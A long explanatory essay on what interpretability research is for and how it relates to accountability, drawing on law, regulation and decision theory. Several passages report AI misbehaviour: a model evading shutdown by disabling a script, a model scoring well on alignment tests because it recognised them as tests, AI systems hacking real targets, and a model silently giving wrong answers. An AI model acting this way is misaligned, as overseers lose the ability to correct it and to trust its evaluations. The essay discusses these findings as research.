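# The Purposes of Interpretability Research and Its Role in Holding AI to Account

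## What interpretability and accountability mean

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how AI systems produce their outputs, or to build systems whose workings people can follow. Accountability is a much older idea from law and public administration. It means that those who hold power over others must explain and defend their actions to someone who can judge those actions and act on the judgement. Interpretability becomes relevant to accountability whenever an organisation uses an AI system to do something it may have to answer for.

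When a lender's computer system scores a loan application and the lender turns it down, people have different questions about the decision. The applicant wants to know whether the lender treated them fairly and what they could do differently next time. The engineer who maintains the system wants to know whether it is working as intended and whether its decisions look sensible. A regulator asks whether the lender is breaking equality law. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) list similar questions in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, though they count compliance with equality law among the builder's own concerns. They also observe that lawyers, regulators and machine-learning specialists all agree that explainable AI is important, but that very few of them find out what the others mean by it.

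### Why a model can be hard to follow

The system that scored the application is a trained model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The lender supplies records of old loans, each marked as repaid or not, and a training program adjusts the weights to make the formula's outputs fit those records as closely as it can. Nobody writes down a rule such as "refuse anyone with two late payments", so any rule the system follows is contained in the weights.

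Some of these formulas are short. Suppose a lender computes

z = 3 + 0.05 × (income in thousands − 40) − 0.8 × (number of late payments)

and then turns z into a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Statisticians call this kind of model a logistic regression. An applicant with an income of 28,000 and one late payment loses 0.6 on income and 0.8 on the late payment. That leaves z at 1.6 and the estimated chance of repayment at about 83%. If the lender insists on 90%, it refuses the loan, and anyone with a calculator can redo the sum and see where the points went.

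A neural network starts with the same operation and repeats it many times. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function to the total and passes the result to the next layer of units. After a layer or two, no single number represents income. Income has been mixed with the other inputs in many sums, and its effect on the result depends on their values.

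Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example that shows how hard this kind of dependence is to describe. Someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If they are told it has three wings, they will probably suppose that it lost one. If they are told it has two, they may decide it is a fly. They will accept that it is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. No single number can express how much the belief depends on the wings, and a neural network can contain millions of values that depend on each other in this way.

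Researchers call such a model a black box. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the term both when an observer has no access to the model's insides and when the observer has access but finds them too complex to understand. The applicant usually has no access, while the lender's engineer can often print out every weight but still cannot tell the applicant what went wrong.

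### Three routes to an explanation

The most direct remedy is to use a model that people can follow, which researchers call an inherently interpretable model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a strict test, which is that a person should be able to take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The short loan formula passes this test, and real lenders use something similar. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models by logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

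Lipton nonetheless does not call any family of models interpretable by nature. A linear formula with enough inputs may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Readers can misinterpret even a short formula if they take its weights at face value. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated.

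A lender that prefers to keep its neural network can have someone construct a post-hoc explanation, meaning one made after the decision. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), a well-known tool for this, varies the inputs around a single case, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The network still makes the decisions, and the formula approximates it only for cases similar to this applicant's. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) reproduces one useful finding, in which LIME traced an image classifier's mislabelling of a husky as a wolf to the snow in the background.

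But the stand-in is a different formula from the one that made the decision, and some scholars think it is too readily called an explanation. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* records a 2022 panel at which Boris Babic of the University of Toronto illustrated the objection with a parole hearing. In his example, a judge denies parole, and the court clerk reports that the reason was the prisoner's orange shirt. The clerk's rationale fits the available data, but other rationales would fit it as well. Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard, on the same panel, compared a partial view of a model to a snapshot of one flat patch of ground that may be part of a mountain.

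Mechanistic interpretability looks for the computations inside a network that cause a behaviour. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, started with 129 two-choice questions that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy dropped to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. Internal patterns that respond to harm were interacting with a pattern tied to refusal, and the combination pulled attention away from the correct option. When the researchers turned down the refusal pattern alone, accuracy rose back to 93%.

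LIME also changes something and observes the effect, but it changes only the inputs. Goel and colleagues changed the suspected cause itself, which is much better evidence that they had found it. Their result covers one narrow behaviour in one model, and they ask readers to treat it like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain whole networks by breaking them down into understandable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's turn towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

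### A vocabulary without agreement

Researchers use these words in conflicting ways. Lipton complains that "the task of interpretation appears underspecified", because papers give many different reasons for wanting interpretability and many accounts of what makes a model interpretable, and often call a model interpretable without arguing for it. Lipton suggests that either everyone agrees on a definition that nobody has managed to write down, or the term is ill-defined. Lipton's reading of the literature points to the second.

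Some writers call human decision-makers interpretable because they can explain their actions. But nobody can step through the workings of a brain, so a loan officer who gives reasons is offering a post-hoc explanation from a black box. Whether the officer counts as interpretable depends on whether the standard is being able to explain a decision or having a decision process that others can follow.

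A report by Broniatowski, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tries to settle the terminology by separating "explanation" from "interpretation". An explanation is an account of the mechanism that led to an output, and an interpretation is what the output means to a person, given the system's purpose and that person's goals. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation is that the software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. Broniatowski also uses the example of a refused rental application. The explanation gives the coefficients of the logistic regression, plugs in the applicant's values and shows that the result falls below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant looks like a risk because they have no rental history, and that they should build one up. An engineer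 can use the coefficients, but most applicants can't and don't need to.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the institute is now revising, distinguishes explainability, which covers "how" the system reached a decision, from interpretability, which covers "why" it did so and what that means for the user. Mittelstadt instead files the question of how a system produced an output under interpretability, which is close to the reverse of NIST's usage. Definitions of "transparency" also differ. Lipton uses it to mean that people can understand how the model works, while Mittelstadt applies it to the institutions around the model and how they designed, tested and governed it. It is most convenient to use "interpretability" broadly, to cover both of NIST's terms, and "explanation" for any account of how or why a system produced an output.

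### Accountability as a relation

Accountability has become vague for a different reason: everybody approves of it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens compares the popular notion to a dustbin full of good intentions. He was writing about the European Union and wanted a definition narrow enough that someone could check whether a given agency was accountable. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

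The definition fits the refused loan fairly well. The actor is the lender, not the model, because the lender chose to use the model and a court cannot fine a model. The forum might be a court, a regulator or a newspaper. Bovens points out that different forums want different information and apply different criteria, so an organisation may satisfy one and fail another. A lawful refusal might satisfy a court, for example, but not a journalist who cares more about whether it was decent.

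The obligation matters because without it the actor decides what to disclose and to whom. It can be informal or legal, as with American rules that require creditors to disclose their principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender that publishes a brochure about its responsible use of AI informs the public but does not answer to any particular person or body. Bovens explicitly excludes this kind of general disclosure from accountability, along with propaganda.

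Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who think that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment. Consequences need only be possible, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. The applicant can question the lender and judge its answer, but has little power to impose consequences and generally needs a court or a regulator to do so. Bovens has a similar doubt about the panels of clients and citizens to which public agencies report, because they often lack any means of judgement or sanction.

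Transparency isn't enough for accountability either, because a lender could publish its entire model without any forum ever examining it. NIST holds that accountability presupposes transparency, and Bovens likewise calls open government a very important prerequisite. People also use "accountable" simply as praise. *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this use, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism by which a forum can call an actor to account. A company that calls its AI accountable may be using the word only in the first sense.

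### What an explanation can supply

According to the political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, part of the work of accountability is "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". The rest is setting and applying standards for judging conduct, and having the means to sanction conduct that falls short.

An explanation of a model provides only some of what the first part requires. In the worked example, it shows that income counted 0.6 against the applicant and the late payment 0.8. A forum can then ask whether the payment really arrived late, and why one late payment weighs more than an income 12,000 below the reference point. The formula does not show other relevant facts, such as that somebody at the lender picked the 90% threshold and it was not learned in training. Nor do the weights show who chose the training data, whether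 anyone tested the system on people like this applicant, or who signed it off. Bovens calls the difficulty of tracing an outcome to particular people in a large organisation the problem of many hands, and explaining the model's arithmetic does not reduce it. The obligation to answer, the standard of judgement and the power to impose a penalty have to come from law, contract or public pressure.

### Explanation and justification

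Under Bovens's definition, the actor must both explain and justify its conduct, and the need for justification is easy to overlook once there is a good explanation. The statement "Your income lowered the score" may be true of the model, but it does not show that income should count, or should count that much. To defend its use of income, the lender would have to argue that income predicts repayment, that the law allows lenders to consider it, and that considering it is fair. None of these claims can be derived from the model's weights, because the first needs evidence about borrowers, the second a reading of the statute, and the third a moral argument.

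An explanation of a model's output can be true and still be a good reason not to act on that output, as in a medical case that Lipton takes from Caruana and colleagues. A model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This correctly described the data, in which asthmatic patients died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. Using the score to decide who needs urgent care would have been dangerous, since it would have given those patients lower priority and taken away the treatment that kept them alive.

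People can also be justified in relying on something without understanding how it works. At the 2022 panel, Babic noted that patients take prescription drugs without understanding the biochemistry because they trust the regulatory process behind the drugs.

NIST's "interpretation" falls somewhere between the two, because Broniatowski describes it as justifying how a system works by reference to the system's purpose. That helps when everyone accepts the purpose, but less when the forum objects to it. For example, a lender can show that its model picks out the most profitable borrowers as intended, but a regulator may still object to selecting borrowers by profitability.

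A person who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation that gives them something to dispute. Writing about the European Union's proposed right to explanation, Lipton asks how anyone could prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing". Lipton suggests that a useful explanation would rest on claims that can be shown to be false, and would come with a way to challenge those claims and change the decision if they fail. An applicant who is told "You had one late payment" can check that claim against a bank statement, but the lender, or someone with power over the lender, must provide the way to challenge it and get the decision changed.

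## Deciding what an explanation is for

Anyone who commissions an explanation has to decide who will use it and for what, because an explanation that serves one use well can be worthless for another. Researchers have often skipped this step. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus, Weller and colleagues, 2020) reports that one policymaker found the technical definition of explainable machine learning "unsettling" because it was about exposing a model's insides and left out the reason for doing so. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) makes a similar criticism and recommends that practitioners begin with the intention behind an explanation and design it from there, instead of starting with a set of techniques.

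Most requests for an explanation have at least one of seven purposes.

| Purpose | Who asks | What counts as success | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing and controlling a model | Developers and engineers | A change guided by the explanation fixes the fault, spares other behaviour and beats simpler methods | A better prompt would have done as well |
| Scientific understanding | Researchers | The explanation predicts something new, and the prediction holds | A neat story about one small model doing one task |
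| Safety assurance | Safety teams, evaluators, company boards | Evidence good enough to decide whether to release or withhold a system | Reassurance that no outsider can check |
| Sensible reliance on outputs | Doctors, loan officers and other users | People accept good outputs and override bad ones more often | People trust the system more but decide no better |
| Legal compliance | Regulators and company lawyers | The account contains what the rule demands, and a second examiner would agree with it | A document on file that nobody can evaluate |
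| Contesting a decision | The person affected, lawyers, courts | The person can dispute a specific claim and get an error corrected | A reason too vague to dispute |
| Public scrutiny | Journalists, campaigners, outside researchers | Outsiders can find a problem and press someone to fix it | Disclosure that nobody has the means to use |

### Testing an explanation against its purpose

The tests for repair are the most exact. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to compare any fix based on interpretability with ordinary remedies, such as rewording the prompt or training the model a little more. The fix should also work in other models and settings, and it should change only what it is meant to change. For example, adjusting a unit that controls whether a model's reviews sound positive should change a review's tone but not its facts.

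The test for scientific understanding is looser, but an explanation can still fail it. Nanda and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, want a claim about a model to yield a prediction that could turn out false. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single pattern of internal activity, removing that pattern should make the model comply with requests it normally refuses.

Explanations meant for users need to be tested with users. Orgad and colleagues propose measuring whether people decide better or faster with the explanation than without it, and they cite earlier work suggesting that explanations do not reliably help. Even an accurate explanation may be unusable. For example, a radiologist who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features can do little with a list of influential pixels.

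Safety assurance has no settled test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits of AI companies' safety before the science can support them, because the companies do not make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute. The companies publish scores on tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the model to do well on those tests. Looking inside the model might supply better evidence, but Orgad and colleagues say that showing a model contains no dangerous mechanism is still a largely unsolved problem, even when its weights are public.

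An applicant who wants to overturn a decision, or get a better one next time, needs to know what they can conclude from an explanation of it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) considers counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the outcome to change. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that a certain combination of income and debt would have earned approval. If that holds only for values very close to the ones the lender gave, the applicant may struggle to achieve them. The paper proposes that each explanation come with a card stating which conclusions it supports and which it does not.

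### What laws and regulators have asked for

Each rule states what it requires, but those requirements have varied widely, so legal compliance is harder to define than it looks. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) compares five laws, proposals and guidelines from the United States and Europe as they stood in September 2023.

The most specific legal duty to explain was in the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which required lenders to give refused applicants accurate principal reasons. Its supporters wanted to help consumers correct errors or improve their credit, and also to discourage discrimination. An officer at one lender said the rule could discourage discrimination because developers choosing variables have to ask themselves whether they are comfortable telling the world what they rely on. If the rule has that effect, it can do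 some good even when no applicant reads the explanation. That matters because other analysts found that the notices rarely gave consumers anything to act on. In 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator warned that reasons taken from an approximate model, which is what LIME produces, might not be accurate enough to comply.

The Federal Reserve's guidance for banks, known as SR 11-7, relied on independent staff inside the bank with the skill and standing to challenge a model and get it changed. It also advised banks to use several tests, since no single one would be conclusive. Unreliable explanation methods suit this approach better than a rule with a pass mark, because a bank's reviewers can weigh one imperfect explanation against other evidence.

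A 2021 Colorado law against unfair discrimination in insurance required insurers to explain how they used outside consumer data. But the state regulator had a small staff to oversee hundreds of insurers and was unlikely to be able to judge technical explanations. Early discussion of the detailed rules therefore focused on outcomes. Insurers would estimate their customers' race from names and addresses, then test for racial disparities. Explanations would mainly help the insurers' own developers pass these tests.

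A liability directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about an AI system and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the harm. Explanations of complex models seldom prove causation, so a claimant with less to prove could have made more use of them.

Idaho's 2019 law opened the records behind pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, to public inspection, and it stopped developers from withholding them as trade secrets. It did not require explanations, and it left outsiders to check the tools without ensuring that anyone would. O'Shaughnessy found little evidence that anyone had used the law. A national organisation had cited it in one successful request for records, but the Idaho groups that O'Shaughnessy consulted had no ongoing work devoted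 to these tools.

O'Shaughnessy concludes that technical explanations are often too complex for understaffed regulators to evaluate, too uncertain to give the clear yes or no that enforcement needs, and too restricted to cover more than a small part of the system and the organisation around it. Developers can tolerate all of these problems because they can run more tests.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) matches interpretability methods to users, and pairs regulators and fairness auditors with tests that measure how much a model relies on a named concept. An auditor could use such a test to check whether a lending model relies on a proxy for ethnicity. But the auditor has to define the concept first, so the test may miss a proxy that nobody thought of.

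Uncertainty is still a problem for newer methods. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document each system's general logic, and a provider might want to file a circuit, meaning a diagram of the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that an audit is worth commissioning only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. A filed circuit should therefore be compatible with what a second analyst would find using the same tool on the same system. The paper concludes that the circuit evidence researchers now produce does not meet that standard. Such evidence could still help an engineer who only wants a lead.

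### An engineer's success and a regulator's question

An explanation can pass every technical test and still be no use for accountability. One example is the refusal pattern that Goel and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which led the model to answer wrongly when a user hinted at harm. The finding is very useful to an engineer because it identifies a cause they can adjust and gives a good idea of what the adjustment will achieve.

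Suppose a consumer protection regulator hears that the model sometimes gives people false answers without warning them. The regulator wants to know whether Anthropic knew, whether it had decided that false answers were better than open refusals, how many ordinary customers received false answers, and whether giving them without warning is misleading under the law. The refusal pattern has no bearing on these questions. The regulator would have to look at company records, customer logs and the statute, and could clear or penalise the company without learning which pattern was responsible.

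Conversely, a comparison of outcomes across racial groups, like the one under discussion in Colorado, might give a regulator grounds to act without showing the insurer's engineers which part of the model to change.

Drawing on work by Metcalf and colleagues, O'Shaughnessy describes another way accountability suffers if only developers use explanations. The developer produces the information about the system, judges it, and decides what to do about it, so in Bovens's terms the actor has become its own forum. The developer may well fix the fault, but outsiders can't tell whether it looked hard enough or chose the cheapest remedy.

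*Explanation for Whom?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), begins with a developer and a regulator who read the same plot of how much each input mattered and disagree about whether it explains anything. Researchers usually judge such a plot by properties like faithfulness, which concern how it relates to the model and have little to do with the question someone wants answered. The paper compares this with a difficulty in the deductive-nomological account, a philosophical theory in which people explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. A sound deduction may still answer the wrong question. For example, someone could reasonably ask of a refused loan "Why did this applicant score below 90%?" or "Why does the lender insist on 90%?", and even a perfect answer to the first question would not answer the second.

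The paper's remedy is a property of records that it calls hospitality. A hospitable record of a decision gives each legitimate question its own marked answer, draws all the answers from the same decision, and shows where they diverge. For the refused loan, it might contain the breakdown of the score, the reason given to the applicant, and a comparison with similar applicants from other groups. The paper recommends this over separate explanations for separate audiences. It would help accountability because a regulator could see whether the reason the lender gave the applicant matches what its engineers know.

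### How researchers now state their aims

Interpretability researchers have recently become more explicit about what their work is for. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues explained Google DeepMind's change of direction. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into many simpler components, and had measured progress largely by how accurately those components reproduced the original activity. In hindsight, the researchers could not say how much a smaller error mattered. They learned far more from practical trials. The tools often disappointed in those trials, but they remained good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

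The team ultimately wants artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to turn out well. The team now chooses a problem that is an obstacle to this and looks for a "proxy task", a test on today's models that shows whether the work is making progress. It tries the simplest methods first.

One of its main examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted an internal pattern associated with noticing tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The team had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers understood very little of the model's internal workings, but they showed that a reassuring safety result was wrong.

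Sometimes the simplest method does not involve looking inside the model. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down mid-task. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it had trouble reconciling finishing the task with allowing the shutdown. When they specified in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and they did not investigate further.

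Orgad and colleagues want the whole field to judge work by what it enables people to do. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, and they define an action as a decision that people would not otherwise have taken. They rate work on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how well they have shown that the action works. Early studies of circuits score low on both, though later researchers built on them. Methods for editing particular facts in a model score high on both.

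Orgad and colleagues also list five audiences and what each needs. Developers need analysis of individual training examples and ways to change the model's behaviour, while engineers who deploy a model need explanations of its errors. Experts such as doctors need explanations in their field's terms, and ordinary users need a simple rationale. Policymakers and auditors get "system-level summaries". A summary may be enough for an official drafting a rule, but an auditor who suspects a breach will want to question what the company chose to summarise.

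The list also sorts people by role, which can be misleading. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, recommend describing what people know separately from what they need. For example, a regulator's data scientist may have an engineer's knowledge but need to find out, as a prosecutor would, whether a company broke the law.

Anthropic's December 2026 update comes closest to the language of accountability. Lindsey gives several reasons for the team's move towards present-day safety work. One is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who monitor only outputs and written reasoning may miss problems. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in notable ways, including hacking real targets, which creates a need for "forensic investigation, root-cause analysis, and legible public communication". The public is therefore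 one of the intended audiences. But if the company that built the model also decides what to investigate and publish, the public is still relying on the company's account of itself.

Upadhyay and Barez (2025), in *Martian interpretability challenge, part 2*, go further and expect interpretability to have its main impact through institutions. (Martian is an interpretability company, and Barez is also a co-author of *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*.) They want tools that let regulators, company boards and safety teams ask better questions and check the answers without relying on a developer's word. One possibility, which they compare to arms control, is that a developer could prove its model lacks a dangerous capability without revealing commercial secrets. Orgad and colleagues adopt much of this view. They would judge interpretability for policy by whether it makes oversight feasible and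 cheaper than blunt measures such as halting a system's deployment.

### Doubts about practical value

Upadhyay and Barez also write that a sceptic of their field could reasonably say its findings do not generalise, engineers hardly use its tools, its successes are partial, and its methods do not scale to large models. There is good evidence for the charge of uselessness. In several comparisons, simple methods did better than sophisticated ones at steering a model's behaviour or detecting harmful requests. Upadhyay and Barez think researchers have hidden this from themselves by "grading on a curve", comparing new interpretability methods only with other interpretability methods. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

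Defenders reply that the record is improving. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, acknowledges that outsiders are often sceptical or dismissive of the field's work, but argues that technical progress has been remarkable and that success stories are multiplying. Orgad and colleagues describe several, including one in which robotics researchers estimated how each training demonstration affected a robot's behaviour, discarded the harmful ones and achieved the best results to date with only 33% of the original data. They admit that such cases make up a small share of the literature, and ask for patience with a young field.

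These successes are a fairly good answer to the criticism that interpretability research is useless for repair, but they do much less to show that it helps with legal compliance or public scrutiny. On policy, Orgad and colleagues cite tools that might help an auditor and laws that call for explanations, but they give no example of a regulator who made a different decision because of an explanation or tool.

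Other critics think the pragmatic turn gives up too much. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability has drawbacks that other methods avoid, so if researchers judge it only by practical results, they will keep the work that outperforms other methods rather than the work that produces understanding. Nanda and colleagues would answer that a practical task can itself test understanding. In one such task, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues to discover it. The criticism has more force for scientists, some of whom defend curiosity-driven research for its own sake, than for regulators, who can use any method that gives a reliable answer.

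### Measuring usefulness with decision theory

Hullman objects in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that both DeepMind's proposal and the checklist from Orgad and colleagues leave unclear what would count as a good result. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, already defines this precisely. The researcher specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available, the information the person will see, and a rule that scores each action in each state. The researcher also needs the true probabilities that connect the information with the states. The value of the information is then the best average result anyone could get with it minus the best average result anyone could get without it.

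An invented case shows how this works. A regulator believes that a system has a 20% chance of being unlawful. Leaving an unlawful system running costs 100, withdrawing a lawful one costs 20, and a correct decision costs nothing. Without any further information, the expected costs are:

- leave it running: 0.2 × 100 = 20
- withdraw it: 0.8 × 20 = 16

The regulator should withdraw the system, even though it is probably lawful.

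Suppose an explanation method flags 90% of unlawful systems and 10% of lawful ones. Out of 100 systems, 20 are unlawful and 80 are lawful, so the method flags 18 unlawful systems and 8 lawful ones. If the regulator withdraws every flagged system, withdrawing the 8 lawful ones costs 160 and missing the 2 unlawful ones costs 200. The total is 360, or 3.6 per system, compared with 16 without the method. The regulator should therefore pay up to 12.4 per system for the explanation.

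An explanation can carry information and still be worth nothing to a regulator. Suppose the method flags 60% of the 20 unlawful systems and 50% of the 80 lawful ones, and the regulator withdraws every flagged system. Withdrawing 40 lawful systems causes a loss of 800, and leaving 8 unlawful ones in use causes another 800. The average loss is 16 per system, the same as if the regulator had ignored the method and withdrawn all 100.

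The value of an explanation also depends on what the regulator could do without it. If a simple comparison of outcomes already flagged 80% of unlawful systems and 10% of lawful ones, the cost would be 5.6 per system, and replacing it with the better explanation would save only 2. This is the reason to compare interpretability with simpler methods.

Hullman concludes, in what she admits is a counterintuitive result, that most explanations cannot add information, because they are calculated from a model and its inputs. They can only help people extract the information already there. The best possible performance on a task is therefore the same whichever explanation method a researcher tests, and if that best is hardly better than guessing from the base rate, the task cannot show whether any method works. However, a real regulator has limited time and skill, and may fall far short of the best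 possible performance without help. Access to something new, such as training records that the company had kept private, would raise the best possible performance.

She also identifies a common flaw in studies of how people use explanations. Researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then assess them by another. In the invented case, a participant with no explanation who tries to be right as often as possible should leave every system running, and will be right 80% of the time. Judged by the regulator's costs, the same participant has made the worse choice every time. Participants in such a study may therefore do poorly only because they misunderstood the goal.

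Decision theory cannot determine the losses, which depend on who is making the decision. Suppose the company that runs the system reverses the regulator's figures, assigning a loss of 20 to leaving an unlawful system running and 100 to withdrawing a lawful one. Even after a flag, the chance that the system is unlawful is only 69%, so the company would do better to keep it running. It would also keep the system running without a flag, so the explanation that is worth 12.4 to the regulator is worth nothing to the company, and the company has no reason of its own to commission it.

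## Deciding whether accountability needs an explanation

Once someone knows what an explanation is for, they can ask whether something easier to provide would serve the same purpose. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that it often would. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and she thinks they have mistaken one possible solution for the problem.

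Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes how Krishnan deals with several of these goals. A loan officer who acts on a model's output needs grounds for believing it, and in Krishnan's view the model's reliability provides them. A regulator who wants to prevent discrimination can compare outcomes between groups, and developers can correct many biases without understanding the model. When the officer and the model disagree, Krishnan suggests it is enough to know which features the model considered.

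She also doubts that explaining how a network works would justify its output. According to a summary by Pedeferri (2021), also titled *Against Interpretability*, she compares this to asking someone why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons fired. But she does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

In medicine, putting reliability ahead of explanation can save lives. The bioethicist Alex John London, whom Buijsman discusses, points out that doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they worked. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed. Durán and Jongsma take a similar view but ask for more than a good test score. A system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test, but they would still call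 it unreliable because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that we can trust a model if it is reliable and people can justify its use. The paper distinguishes motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeal judge reviews the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion and does not try to find out what moved the trial judge. Similarly, a patient placed low in the queue for a kidney deserves to hear why that position is fair, given everyone's medical need and chances of survival, which a description of the algorithm would not explain.

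One of their examples suggests that this is too hasty. They imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that marks patients down by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. They use it to show that transparency does not guarantee trust, since people who understood the algorithm would trust it less. But that distrust would be deserved. Few auditors would think to compare outcomes by type of car, so looking inside the model is by far the easiest way to find this fault.

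### What testing, records and liability can establish

Outcome testing can show how often a system is wrong, who is affected by its errors, and whether a competing system does better. Suppose an auditor takes 2,000 loan applications with similar incomes and debts, half from each of two ethnic groups, and finds that the lender approved 700 from one group and 550 from the other. The lender must now justify the gap, even though nobody has examined how its model works. The test does not show what caused the gap or which of the 450 refusals in the second group were mistakes. It is also hard to find out whether the refused applicants would have repaid, because they never got the loan.

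A gap also does not show what the lender should do about it. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) considers a credit system that underrates a minority group. Raising every score in that group might lead to loans for members who cannot repay, and the defaults would harm the community the change was meant to help.

Kroll would rather examine how people designed the system. Whoever puts a system into use has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and others can ask them to justify that decision. Design documents, specifications and test results can show what the designers wanted, which trade-offs they made, and what they knew about the system's faults. A regulator needs this kind of evidence to decide whether a company was careless. This approach depends on honest records, though, and Kroll says that poorly documented systems with serious effects on people are remarkably common. He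 thinks such systems deserve suspicion.

Liability determines who pays when a system causes harm. Kroll compares the use of inadequate technology to malpractice. Doctors cannot foresee every outcome, but the law can still hold them liable for falling below a standard of care. A court could apply such a standard to a lender without knowing how its network computes a score. Liability also gives companies a reason to be careful. But a claimant still has to connect the harm to the system, and damages paid years later come too late for someone who needed a loan.

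In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Newman argues that explanation must come with testing, independent audits and liability, because users should not have to force changes themselves. Newman's example is the students in England whose exam grades came from a simple algorithm that used their schools' past results and so favoured rich schools. The students learned how it worked and were outraged. But the case also supports explanation, since they could object to that rule only because they knew about it.

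### Replies from fairness and from better outcomes

Many defenders of explanation care about the person affected, whatever the outcome. Buijsman collects several of their arguments. Vredenburgh holds that people need explanations to speak up for their own interests, both in planning how to get what they want from a system of rules and in getting mistakes put right. Lazar's concern is democratic legitimacy. An AI system gives some people power over others, and that power needs a check even when its holders use it well. On these views, an applicant whom the lender refuses correctly but without explanation still has a complaint. (What the law owes such a person, including any right to an explanation, is a separate matter.)

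Information about the whole system can meet part of this demand. If people know what a system is for, how its designers measure success, and how often it fails, they can object to its use. Buijsman proposed this kind of transparency himself, but admits that it does not help someone who accepts the system but thinks it got their own case wrong.

He aims his newer argument at people who care only about outcomes. Krishnan and London assume that a more accurate model leads directly to better decisions, but in high-stakes settings a person usually decides after seeing the model's output. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without help, they were right 55.5% of the time. With advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, they were right 53.9% of the time, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements.

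People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose assistant was 85% accurate spent less time on the task and did worse than those whose assistant was 75% accurate.

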